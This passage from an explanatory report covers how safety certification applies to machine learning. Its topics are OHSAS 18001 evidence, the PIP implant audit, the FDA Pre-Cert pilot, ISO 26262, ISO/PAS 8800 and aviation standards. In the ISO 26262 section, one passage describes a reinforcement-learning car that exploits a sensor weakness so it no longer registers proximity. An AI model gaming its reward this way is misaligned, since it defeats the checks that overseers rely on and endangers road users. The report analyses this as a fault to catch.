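The best numbers come from outside software, in a study of OHSAS 18001, a management-system standard for workplace safety since replaced by ISO 45001. The standard required companies to set up procedures for managing hazards but did not require a low injury rate, so researchers can test whether the procedures reduced injuries. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data. They matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about as likely to seek certification, and compared how injuries changed in each group. Certification reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by an estimated 24 per cent. The workplaces that sought certification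 also had fewer cases to begin with.

A Danish study published the same year reached a different conclusion. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified system with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14 per cent lower two years before certification, and was practically unchanged, at 15 per cent lower, three years after it. Dyreborg and colleagues cannot tell whether safer workplaces chose to get certified or workplaces became safer while preparing for the audit. If preparation was responsible, the standard did some good before certification, and the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

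Both studies found that certified workplaces are safer on average. A buyer choosing between suppliers can use this fact whatever its cause, but a government that makes certification compulsory cannot rely on it, because careless companies will then get certificates too. Compulsory certification will help only if getting certified itself makes workplaces safer, as in the American study.

The same reasoning applies to a certificate for managing AI, but the evidence only partly applies. Workplace injuries result fairly directly from the working practices that OHSAS 18001 covers, and they are common enough to count at hundreds of sites. A trained network's errors depend less directly on the company's procedures. Two equally well-run companies could train detectors that miss different pedestrians, and an average over companies would not reveal either failure.

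### The PIP breast implants

An audit can also fail because the manufacturer cheats. In 2010 the French authorities established that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had made breast implants from industrial silicone that did not comply with quality standards. PIP's auditor was the German company TÜV Rheinland, which was what EU law calls a notified body, an independent assessor that checks high-risk devices before the manufacturer may sell them. According to the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

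Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone. The German courts asked the Court of Justice what the auditor had been required to inspect.

The EU directive then in force required the auditor to examine a dossier describing the implant's design, manufacture and performance, to audit PIP's quality system, including an inspection of the premises, and to return periodically to make sure that PIP was applying that system. The auditor could also arrive unannounced, carry out tests and demand records, but the Court ruled that it had no general obligation to do any of these things. It did have a duty to be alert, and had to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. But an auditor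 who reads no invoices and opens no implants is unlikely to find such evidence. The routine duties did not require anyone to compare the implants leaving the factory with the one described in the dossier.

The European Union responded in 2013 with a recommendation that notified bodies visit manufacturers without notice. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) then turned several of the auditor's powers into duties:

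| | Directive in force for PIP | Regulation of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine audits | Periodically | At least every 12 months |
| Unannounced audits | Optional | At least once every five years |
| Tests of finished devices | Optional | The auditor tests samples from production or from the market |
| Purchased materials | The auditor may ask for records | For the highest-risk devices, the auditor tests essential materials and, where appropriate, checks that the quantities bought match the number of devices made |

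If a sample differs from the approved design, the auditor must now suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate. A lead auditor normally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

Some of these rules may not last. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that auditors should again need a specific cause to visit unannounced, and that they should carry out routine audits every two years where no safety issues have arisen. The Commission argues that the present rules cost too much and keep some devices off the market, and it expects its simplifications as a whole to save more than €3 billion a year. Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará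 en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

In the PIP case, the auditor didn't check the manufacturer's account against its purchases or the implants. People who distrust process evidence sometimes cite the case, but the invoices that Schmitt wanted the auditor to read are process evidence too. Product tests can also be cheated. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that ran their full emissions controls only under test conditions.

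An AI developer could cheat in similar ways, for instance by testing one version of a network and selling another. An assessor could easily expose this by sampling cars and comparing the file in each, bit by bit, with the file that the testers used. A false account of the training data would be harder to catch. A laboratory can analyse a sample of silicone, but a file of weights does not normally reveal which images the developer used to train the network. To check the developer's account, an assessor would need the equivalent of PIP's invoices, such as data purchase records and training logs from a source that the developer does not control.

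### The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

In 2017 the FDA began testing whether it could shift part of its scrutiny from medical software to the companies that develop it. The agency thought its rules, which date from 1976, were too rigid for software that developers update so often. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung, and FDA staff made two-day visits to each (*RAPS's companies reflect on first steps in digital health*). The FDA chose only nine because a federal agency needs special approval to collect the same information from ten or more organisations.

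The FDA planned to conduct an "excellence appraisal" of each company, covering matters such as leadership, risk management and testing, and then give the company's products a shorter review. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), lists the premises behind this plan, the first of which is that consistent, rigorous use of suitable processes results in safe and effective software. The pilot did not test this premise by following how patients fared with each company's devices.

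The agency tested only whether reviewers could reach sound decisions when information about the company replaced some of the information about the device. Staff first took past applications and replaced part of the software documentation with a summary of an appraisal. Medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers needed either a bare statement that the company had passed or a report detailed enough to study in depth. The agency then planned to run ordinary reviews of new devices alongside mock reviews based on appraisals, but it found few suitable devices. The early appraisals also had no criteria fixed in advance, so their results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions.

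The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach was impractical under existing law. It could not require companies to supply the extra information, for example, and any new rules it set for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot. A change in the law could remove these obstacles.

The FDA also found that an appraisal of the company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, a finding that would still hold after such a change. It found these reviews especially valuable for higher-risk and novel ones. Even among low-risk devices, it was not yet ready to identify any that it could approve based on an appraisal alone.

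The agency still saw a use for appraisals. Information about how a company develops software applies to many of its products, so reviewers don't need to re-examine it for each device and can concentrate on what is specific to that device. Staff also learned more from figures on how well a company's processes worked over time, such as defects, complaints and withdrawn releases, than from its written procedures alone.

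For a network that looks for tumours in scans, it makes sense to assess the process and the product separately. An appraisal of the process can establish that the company keeps its test patients out of the training data and investigates complaints. The reviewer needs the network's results on patients to find out how many tumours it misses.

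## What fails when ISO 26262 is applied to a neural network

In 2017, Salay and colleagues searched the ten parts of ISO 26262's first edition for places where it should treat a machine-learned component differently from ordinary software. They found them only in the part on hazard analysis and in Part 6, on software. The problems concern the definition of a hazard, the faults that engineers look for, the use of training data in place of a specification, networks that replace a whole software architecture, and techniques that assume someone wrote the code.

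ISO 26262's treatment of hazards and faults needs only modest changes. The standard defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. But a driver who overestimates an automated steering system may stop watching the road, and one who relies on it for long enough may lose the skill to take over. Either can lead to a crash without any malfunction. The standard requires developers to consider foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues think that label is too simple for gradual changes in how people drive, and they recommend a broader definition of hazard.

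They also consider reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A car that loses reward for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is. This failure is unusual, but engineers can trace it to a fault in the reward, so ISO 26262's existing rules cover it.

A neural network can have faults that code reviewers would not look for, such as a badly chosen arrangement of layers or a flawed training set. These faults still lead to the same kind of failure as most software faults, a wrong output for some input. Salay and colleagues therefore propose no change to the standard's failure analysis and ask only for fault-finding tools that suit machine learning, such as one that traces misclassifications to bad training data.

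### The gap between the safety goal and the software

The problem with training data is more serious. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers from the certification company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts supplier Bosch, had described it in 2012. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* starts with airbags. The safety goal is that the airbag opens in an accident and at no other time. Software cannot detect "an accident", so engineers write the specification on the assumption that an accident is any event with more than a certain acceleration in a certain direction. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag opened, and the car crashed.

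The airbag software had done what its specification required and could have passed every check in the V-model. But the engineers made their assumption before they wrote any code, so they could at least examine it in advance and estimate how often it would be wrong.

Engineers who build a camera system that recognises objects have no such assumption to examine. They have perhaps thousands of hours of recordings with each object labelled, but these cover a tiny share of the situations a car can meet. So they choose a general-purpose learner and adjust its parameters until its outputs match the labels. The rule that connects pixels to pedestrians emerges only after the engineers have written the requirements and design documents that should have relied on it. The rule may also be wrong. Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of a straight line that closely fits a handful of samples from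 a sine curve.

This leaves a gap in the V-model between the safety goals, which concern cars and people, and the software requirements, which would be much the same for any learning system. Reviews and unit tests can show that the team built the learner correctly, or as Spanfelner and colleagues put it, that "neurons behave like neurons", but they cannot show that the trained network recognises obstacles. Training does not fill the gap either, because it only makes the network fit the training examples.

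A network can miss a pedestrian without containing a software error in the usual sense, because its training examples are its only specification, and it meets that specification if it handles those correctly. Spanfelner and colleagues still see a systematic fault in the choice of model or training examples.

They propose to treat these failures as ISO 26262 treats random hardware failures, by accepting that some will remain and estimating how often they occur. For a video system, engineers would list the factors that make recognition worse and test combinations of them, leaving out only the very rare ones. They would measure the rate of false detections in these tests, then work out how often a false detection coincides with the other conditions needed to violate the safety goal. They would compare the result with an accepted rate and keep counting violations after the cars are on sale. For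 a radar that might mistake a drinks can for a car, engineers could estimate how often a can lies at the critical distance and angle, or run the whole system on a large body of real data and count its mistakes.

Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to cover failures of nominal performance. The committee left these out of Part 6, and SOTIF covers them instead. The proposal would have moved the standard some way towards artifact evidence, because the case for safety would have rested on a measured property of the finished system. Spanfelner and colleagues did not think outsiders could set the tests yet, because the technology was too new and companies kept too much of it secret. The company would therefore choose the tests, and an assessor would judge its method of testing.

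Salay and colleagues are less pessimistic about the V-model. The requirement "identify pedestrians" is abstract, but an engineer can trace it to a hazard. A team can also write detailed requirements for the training data and check the data against them. The data will never be complete, but test cases for ordinary software are also incomplete, and testers use coverage as a substitute for completeness. Salay and colleagues add that people may need examples as well as rules to learn a category like "pedestrian". If so, machine learning may be the only way to build a function that recognizes it. They would therefore relax the demand for a complete specification where nobody can meet it, but they say engineers should program the function in the ordinary way if they can write one.

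### Techniques that assume code

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. The researchers assessed the 34 unit-level techniques because they assumed that a learned component would be a single unit inside a conventionally programmed system.

Some ISO 26262 techniques work on a neural network without modification. Testers can try boundary values or guess at likely errors without knowing how the component was built. They can also inject faults by breaking connections or changing weights at random. Other techniques, such as the walk-through, need adapting. About 40 per cent of the techniques, roughly fourteen, do not apply at all. One is the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, since a network has no equivalent of a named variable. The highly recommended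 techniques that carry over unchanged are mostly for the lower ASILs, so they offer the least help with the highest-risk components.

The 40 per cent figure can mislead because a network may fail the purpose of a rule that does not apply to it. The rule against confusing variable names, for example, is irrelevant to a network, but it exists to keep code clear enough for people to find its bugs, and a network fails that purpose completely. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state the purpose and require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques, without specifying which ones. This would also help programmers who work in functional or logic languages, which the present rules fit poorly. For a neural network, though, the new wording would mostly make the problem explicit, because a developer would have to name an accepted technique for making the network clear, and that depends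 on progress in interpretability research.

### How many methods survive

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki gave the losses a score. They worked from the same edition but counted 83 methods. For each ASIL $a$, the score is

$$S_a = \frac{\sum_m C_m R_{m,a}}{\sum_m R_{m,a}}$$

Both sums run over the methods $m$ of one type, either verification or testing. The weight $R_{m,a}$ is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that ASIL and 1 if it recommends it. $C_m$ is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the weighted share of methods that engineers can still use.

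Suppose the only verification methods were walk-throughs, inspection and static analysis, with their ratings from the 2018 edition. Reviewers cannot use the first two because the component is unreadable, but assume that a tool can still carry out static analysis.

| Method | $C$ | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
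| Static code analysis | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The average over the four levels is 0.45, although only one method in three survives. Salay and Czarnecki did the same for the real methods and got these averages:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

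The scores hardly vary between ASILs. Each row covers only one obstacle, but a pedestrian detector has both. Salay and Czarnecki give no combined score, but their figures limit it. A method that fails under either obstacle alone will also fail under both, so the combined score is at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The score is lowest if the two obstacles rule out entirely different methods. Testing then loses 0.48 to the missing specification and another 0.03 to opacity, which leaves 0.49. The same calculation for verification gives a result below zero, so the verification score could be zero.

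The lower limit for testing rests on the assumption that a method that works despite each obstacle separately also works when they occur together, which may be false. A tester without a specification can sometimes read the code to work out what it should do, and one who cannot read the code can consult the specification, but a tester with neither may have no way to determine what the code should do.

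The scores may also be too high for neural networks for a different reason. They account for missing specifications and unreadable software, but a network also lacks statements and branches. Salay and Czarnecki say elsewhere in their report that the standard's structural coverage measures do not apply directly to a network and need substitutes. A testing score of 0.97 leaves little room for the loss of those measures, so it was probably calculated as if they were usable.

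### Whether compliance still says anything about risk

Process-based standards may fail for neural networks because compliance is no longer closely related to risk, a view supported by Spanfelner and colleagues' argument. A team could review its documents, test every neuron, and file the results, yet still not know which pedestrians the car will fail to detect.

The scores, however, suggest that opacity does more damage to the inspection of artifacts than to process. Opacity alone leaves testing almost intact but removes about three quarters of verification. It rules out methods in which people look inside the software, such as walk-throughs and inspections. A team can still analyse hazards, keep records of its data and hand its tests to an independent group, and eight of the standard's ten parts needed no special treatment for machine learning. Opacity would affect a standard that relied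 entirely on experts reading the finished software more than it affects ISO 26262, and it would hardly affect NHTSA's braking rule, which relies on driving the car.

The second diagnosis is closer to the truth about opacity, but it still leaves process-based standards with a problem. ISO 26262 prescribes reviews and inspections, and these are a large part of the reason to believe that its other activities reduce risk. In the earlier example from Guerra and Hinde's model, which treats checks as barriers, dropping inspection would raise the number of faults left per thousand lines from 0.6 to 1.5. A network's errors cannot be counted per thousand lines, so these figures do not apply to it, but the same reasoning does. Complying with the methods that remain usable still reduces risk, but by less than a buyer would expect from the ASIL on the certificate.

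The missing specification is a different problem because it weakens both process and artifact evidence. Engineers can run requirements-based tests only where they have requirements. They can compare a detector's output with a labelled image, but no document specifies which other images the result covers.

Known errors are another problem. Part 6 requires unit tests to show that the software has its specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that every failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment, at every ASIL. Programmers can follow this rule because they can correct any error they know about. But a network nearly always gets some test images wrong, and its developers release it anyway. For example, SMIRK's engineers chose their confidence threshold knowing that it would let some false detections through.

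Salay and Czarnecki say that the acceptable error rate should depend on the ASIL, but they suggest no rates. ISO 26262 sets such targets only for hardware. Any committee certifying a pedestrian detector has to decide how many misses are tolerable, and that limit applies to the finished product, however carefully the company developed it.

### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki try to repair Part 6 while keeping its principle that enough rigour makes software safe. They amend three of its requirements and add twelve, most of which prescribe activities. The team must check its data against written requirements, analyse whether its training procedure represents safety properly, and justify in the safety case any model that is harder to interpret than the task demands. The team must also find out why each test passed or failed, since a detector might recognise a pedestrian only because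 of the zebra crossing underneath.

Their most important amendment requires developers to write the strongest partial specification they can. Limits on a pedestrian's height are one type. Another is the invariant, a change to the input that should leave the output alone. If $F$ is the classifier and $g$ is a function that adds snow to an image, the requirement is

$$F(g(I)) = F(I)\quad\text{for every image } I.$$

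An equivariant is a change to the input that should change the output in a matching way. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the box that SMIRK's network draws around a pedestrian should too. Constraints can also come from the surroundings. For example, a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin.

Engineers can use such constraints throughout development. They can add snow to existing images and keep the labels, choose a type of network that satisfies a constraint by design, or penalise violations during training. After training, they can try to prove that the network satisfies the constraint, and a monitor in the car can check each output against it.

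A network can satisfy a partial specification and still miss every pedestrian. If it outputs "no pedestrian" for every image, it satisfies the height limit, because it never labels a tall object a pedestrian, and it satisfies every invariant, because its output never changes. Only a sufficient condition, such as the rule about limbs, torso and head, would expose the failure, and nobody can state that rule in terms of pixels. The constraints that are easiest to write therefore do little to catch missed pedestrians unless engineers combine them with labelled examples. If the network detects a pedestrian in one image, an invariant can then require it to detect the same pedestrian in snow.

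For high ASILs, Salay and colleagues doubt that more training data alone can ever bring the error rate low enough. They would add other protections, such as a second detector with a different design and different training data. The later report describes a car that, when the network is unsure, falls back on a simple programmed rule that treats anything under eight feet tall as a pedestrian.

Its most ambitious pattern is the safety envelope, in which engineers replace a requirement they cannot specify with a stricter one that they can. For example, a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, and engineers can program obstacle detection. The network then only improves the driving within limits that ordinary software enforces. This works if the stricter behaviour is acceptable. It does not help when a car must hit one of two obstacles and must identify which is a person.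 It would also be dangerous in an emergency brake like SMIRK, because braking hard for every traffic cone is one of the two hazards that Borg and colleagues set out to prevent.

Later work specifies how well the system must perceive pedestrians instead of defining what a pedestrian is. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) propose that engineers list what the car needs to perceive, including a pedestrian's pose and activity, and the conditions that make this harder, such as poor light, unusual clothing or a partly hidden body. The specification then sets a detection range and limits on uncertainty and delay for each driving situation. An assessor can test a finished detector against requirements like these, though someone still has to label the pedestrians.

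*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses such limits while the car is driving. It starts with a controller that would be safe if perception were perfect, and a "perception contract" that limits how large the perception error may be. The method then corrects the network's estimates of the distance to the car ahead and the distance from the centre of the lane, so that the controller stays safe despite rain or fog. An instrument can measure both distances, so a bound on their error is much easier to state than one for a label such as "pedestrian".

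Other researchers disagreed about how much of the standard had to change. Radlak (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, fits data requirements and performance measures into the standard's existing phases and documents. Henriksson (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, reports three adaptations that are needed before developers can comply. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) says that some process requirements cannot apply to learned units, but cites as a precedent that ISO 26262 already exempts model-based development from some of its rules. An exemption is reasonable if something else serves the purpose of the missing check. In model-based development, engineers can review the model from which a tool generates the code, but a trained network has no equivalent that they can read. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025)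 explains that the committee behind ISO/PAS 8800 later chose to tailor the existing lifecycle to AI.

### End-to-end driving

All these repairs assume that the network is one component among others. In an end-to-end system, a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, without separate software to find the lane or plan a path. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not allow this.

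Their main reason is that the standard relies on a stable hierarchy of units. Assessors understand a complex system by understanding its parts, and they can reuse what they know about a part as long as it stays the same. An end-to-end network has layers, but these are a general mechanism for running whatever the training produces. Even if researchers found regions with distinct functions, retraining could rearrange them. Salay and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that an end-to-end system sometimes needs exponentially more training data than one with a programmed architecture. Both studies of Part 6 assumed a programmed architecture, so their figures do not apply to end-to-end systems, where the losses would presumably be greater.

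Much of the industry has nevertheless chosen end-to-end systems. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are all developing them. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) explains that engineers cannot write rules for an effectively unlimited range of driving situations. A system trained as a whole can form whatever internal representations suit the driving task, and with millions of hours of data from large fleets it learns responses to roadworks and emergency vehicles that nobody programmed.

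*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that public evidence for the safety of end-to-end driving systems consists mostly of benchmark results, and that formal verification is much less developed. Standards like ISO 26262 expect engineers to list the ways a component can fail, and *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) observes that the best-performing end-to-end networks fit these standards worst. The paper partly addresses this problem with a method that calculates the range of steering commands a network could produce for a whole set of possible camera images. If that range lies within safe limits, the network is safe for every image in the set, including those nobody tested. So far the evidence for the method comes from a simulator, with two roads, one camera, and steering as the only learned command.

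Hazard analysis seems to transfer better, as it did for single components. *UniSTPA* (2025) applies an established method to a system that navigates motorways, and traces hazards back to data quality, network design and the training objective. This analysis does not require the network to have separate units.

Some developers have kept part of the structure that Salay and colleagues wanted to protect. Waymo told Axios that it had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they could not meet its safety requirements at its scale of operation. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying this, since its rivals promote the simpler end-to-end approach, but its engineering choices are consistent with that claim. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model that engineers can train end to end but that also produces an explicit list of objects and road features that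 other software can check. Waymo (2026) has added an independent layer in the car that monitors every path the main system proposes. That layer also uses AI, so an assessor has to examine it too.

In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end system from NVIDIA does the core driving, while a conventional safety system runs alongside it. This is close to a safety envelope. An assessor could apply ISO 26262 to the conventional system and assume that the network can fail in any way, provided that the conventional system can prevent a crash by itself. To do so, it has to recognise dangers on the road, and if it uses a trained network to find pedestrians, the assessor again has a component with no complete specification and unreadable weights, though it is smaller than the driving network.

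## Safety standards rewritten for machine learning

Salay and Czarnecki tried to adapt Part 6 of ISO 26262 itself to machine learning, while the standards committees mostly wrote new documents to use alongside it. These documents focus less on code, which is fairly generic for a neural network, and more on the training data, the training process and the trained network's test performance.

### Harm without a malfunction

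For cars, the first step was ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, which covers harm from a function that works as designed but not well enough. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) describes its scope as hazards that arise from "functional insufficiencies". These can be in the specification, for example if the requirements for a braking system omit people lying in the road, or in a component's performance, for example if the network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat. Such a weakness does harm only when something in the surroundings exposes it, such as an unlit road at night. Engineers call this a triggering condition, and they have to look for both the weakness and the trigger.

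This suits a pedestrian detector much better than Part 6 does, because nobody has to find a malfunction. But ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on the system interpreting its surroundings through sensors, so it would not apply to an AI program that tunes an engine. Similarly, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a case study of a network that estimates a battery's charge, does not need it.

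### ISO/PAS 8800 and a stop-sign detector

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It is a "publicly available specification", a step short of a full International Standard. According to its introduction, the committee could not write detailed process or product requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because the uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. ISO/PAS 8800 instead requires each project to build its own assurance argument and prescribes the kinds of work that should support it.

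In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through an example for the British standards body BSI: a network that finds traffic signs for a self-driving vehicle on British roads. Hawkins also co-wrote the paper on the "inductive gap".

The work starts with requirements. Engineers analyse the hazards of the whole vehicle under the older standards and decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. (Hawkins does not give the number.) From the number of signs the vehicle will meet, they calculate an acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The camera records each sign in many frames, so they also decide how many of those frames need a detection. The vehicle's top speed and worst-case braking determine how early the detections must come. This gives three requirements for the network:

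- It must detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must report one in fewer than 1 per cent of frames (the most natural reading of an ambiguous sentence).
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The derivation is process evidence, but it produces limits that a tester can check on the finished network, which Part 6 never did for software. These limits are weaker than they look. Successive frames show the same sign, with the same dirt on it and in the same light, so misses are not independent. If they were, a 5 per cent miss rate would make the chance of missing a sign in ten frames running $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. A detector can score 95 per cent by always finding nineteen signs out of twenty and never finding the twentieth. At 30 frames a second, the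 1 per cent limit on false detections allows a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the rest of the vehicle's software has to filter them out, perhaps by checking a map.

The team then translates the three requirements into mean average precision, a single score that machine-learning engineers use. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. The network must score at least 0.90 in every listed condition of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. A network can get a high combined score and still fail one requirement, so the team has to justify the threshold. Hawkins suggests showing that a box that fails on overlap also fails the 1.2-metre limit. For safety, the team needs to show the converse, that every box that places a sign more than 1.2 metres off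 also fails on overlap.

Next come requirements for the data. The team has about 52,000 images with 43 classes of sign, all from German roads.

| Data requirement | How the team meets it |
|---|---|
| Images must represent those from the vehicle's own camera | The camera was a different one, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs must be ones found on UK roads | The team removes images of signs that do not apply in the UK |
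| Each box must contain the whole sign, even a partly hidden one | The team trains the labellers and checks random samples of their work |
| Every type of sign must have the same number of examples | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
| Every viable combination of conditions must appear | The team adds synthetic images, because too few show heavy rain |

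Training the labellers is process evidence, while the counts and samples, as measurements of the data, fall between process and artifact evidence.

The training step yields mostly process evidence, in a log of each decision and the reason for it. The engineers start from the weights of a network in a self-driving truck, which saves computing time. They train many candidates, discard those that miss the requirements on internal test data, and pick the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. Its scores are artifact evidence, but they slightly overstate the network's performance because the team used the same images to choose it. The data requirements also leave open a question about the truck's weights, because the team checked the German images but the network also learned from whatever images the truck's developers used. Hawkins justifies reusing the weights on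 the grounds that the two vehicles meet similar scenes.

Verification gives the strongest artifact evidence. People not involved in development assemble new images, with extra examples of extreme conditions and of combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. A tool that combines tests with mathematical proof then finds how much haze the network tolerates. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins wants the network to be at least as good in fog as a competent driver, but reports no test of drivers in the same haze. If the network tolerates too little haze, the team can improve it or restrict where the vehicle may drive. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires tests of the AI system once it is installed in the larger system.

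The assurance argument connects these results to the claim that the network is safe enough for its job. AMLAS, the York method behind SMIRK's safety case, does much the same. The argument can reveal a missing link between the results and the claim, such as the unproved step from overlap to metres, but it is neither a record of work nor a measurement.

Hawkins's example ends before the vehicle goes on sale, but ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the vehicle in use, through field data and periodic re-evaluation of the argument. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how a vehicle can detect possible problems without knowing the right answers, by checking whether new images differ from the training data or whether the network's confidence has dropped. Engineers later label some of the images and measure the true error rate. The monitoring plan is process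 evidence, while the error rate is artifact evidence and the only evidence here that comes from real use. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), weaknesses found in operation should lead to new requirements, which start the cycle again.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation had a similar problem with DO-178C, under which engineers are expected to trace source code to requirements, because nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, therefore proposed "learning assurance" in a series of concept papers. The second issue, from 2024, defines it as planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the team has found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the component performs at a specified level, including on unseen data. This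 definition covers both the process and the product.

EASA replaces the V-model with a W-shaped process. The first V runs from the requirements through data and training to checks of the trained model. The second covers converting the model into software or hardware for the aircraft and checking that version. The data requirements resemble those of ISO/PAS 8800. Applicants must be able to trace where the data came from, control the labelling, and keep the training and test data independent. EASA suggests that low-risk applications could share some data between the training and test sets. That would save effort but make the test results less informative, since a network can do well on images it has already learned.

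The larger difference from road vehicles is that EASA restricts which components may use a neural network, while ISO/PAS 8800 is not limited to particular vehicle functions. Under the 2024 paper, EASA will initially accept supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only in components below Levels A and B, the two most critical levels for aircraft software. Unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, is limited to Level D or lower. EASA explains that it has little operational experience and that there is not yet an acceptable way to meet some of the objectives at the highest levels. It managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to look for such methods. EASA's caution seems right given the evidence. If process and tests together cannot yet support a claim of extreme reliability, a regulator can still approve a network for jobs that do not require that reliability.

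Industry is writing a matching standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two standards bodies responsible, describes the seventh draft. The draft covers only supervised learning that stops before the aircraft enters service, and nothing above Level C in aircraft. For air traffic control software, it goes one level higher than EASA's 2024 paper allowed. As in DO-178C, developers must satisfy a list of objectives that depends on how serious a failure would be. But the presentation also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. The objectives still largely concern development, but the draft would make a measured result part of compliance.

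### Sorting AI by whether the old methods work

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers an earlier step: deciding whether a given technology needs new methods at all. It sorts AI into three classes. Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the system the properties it needs. Class III is technology for which they cannot identify such methods. A second scale, the usage level, describes how directly the AI affects safety, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on it, so a Class II network that only advises an operator is less of a concern than one that applies the brakes.

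The class depends on the problem as well as the program. If a known physical law connects inputs to outputs, a learned model may be transparent and complete enough for engineers to check against that law. No such law defines which pixels represent a pedestrian, so a pedestrian detector is Class II at best. For technology outside Class I, TR 5469 divides the work into acquiring data, deriving the model and running it. Engineers choose the properties they need at each stage and set acceptance criteria for them.

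The scheme helps a manufacturer avoid unnecessary work on simple models. For a difficult network, though, the important boundary is between Class II and Class III, and an assessor must still judge whether the additional methods are good enough, which is the question they wanted help with.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information but sets no requirements. Part 1 of its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for using AI within a safety function, protecting an AI system with conventional software, and using AI to develop safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Engineers are meant to use Part 1 with existing functional safety standards.

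### What is finished

By late 2026, car manufacturers had a published specification, but aviation was still waiting for its main standard.

| Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024; due for revision |
| ISO 26262, third edition | Working drafts in the first half of 2026 |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2 published in March 2024; proposed Issue 3 in June 2026 |
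| EASA proposal on AI trustworthiness | Published for consultation in November 2025 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, with publication due on 31 December 2026 |
| TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 |
| TS 22440 | Draft; comments on Part 3 closed in April 2026 |

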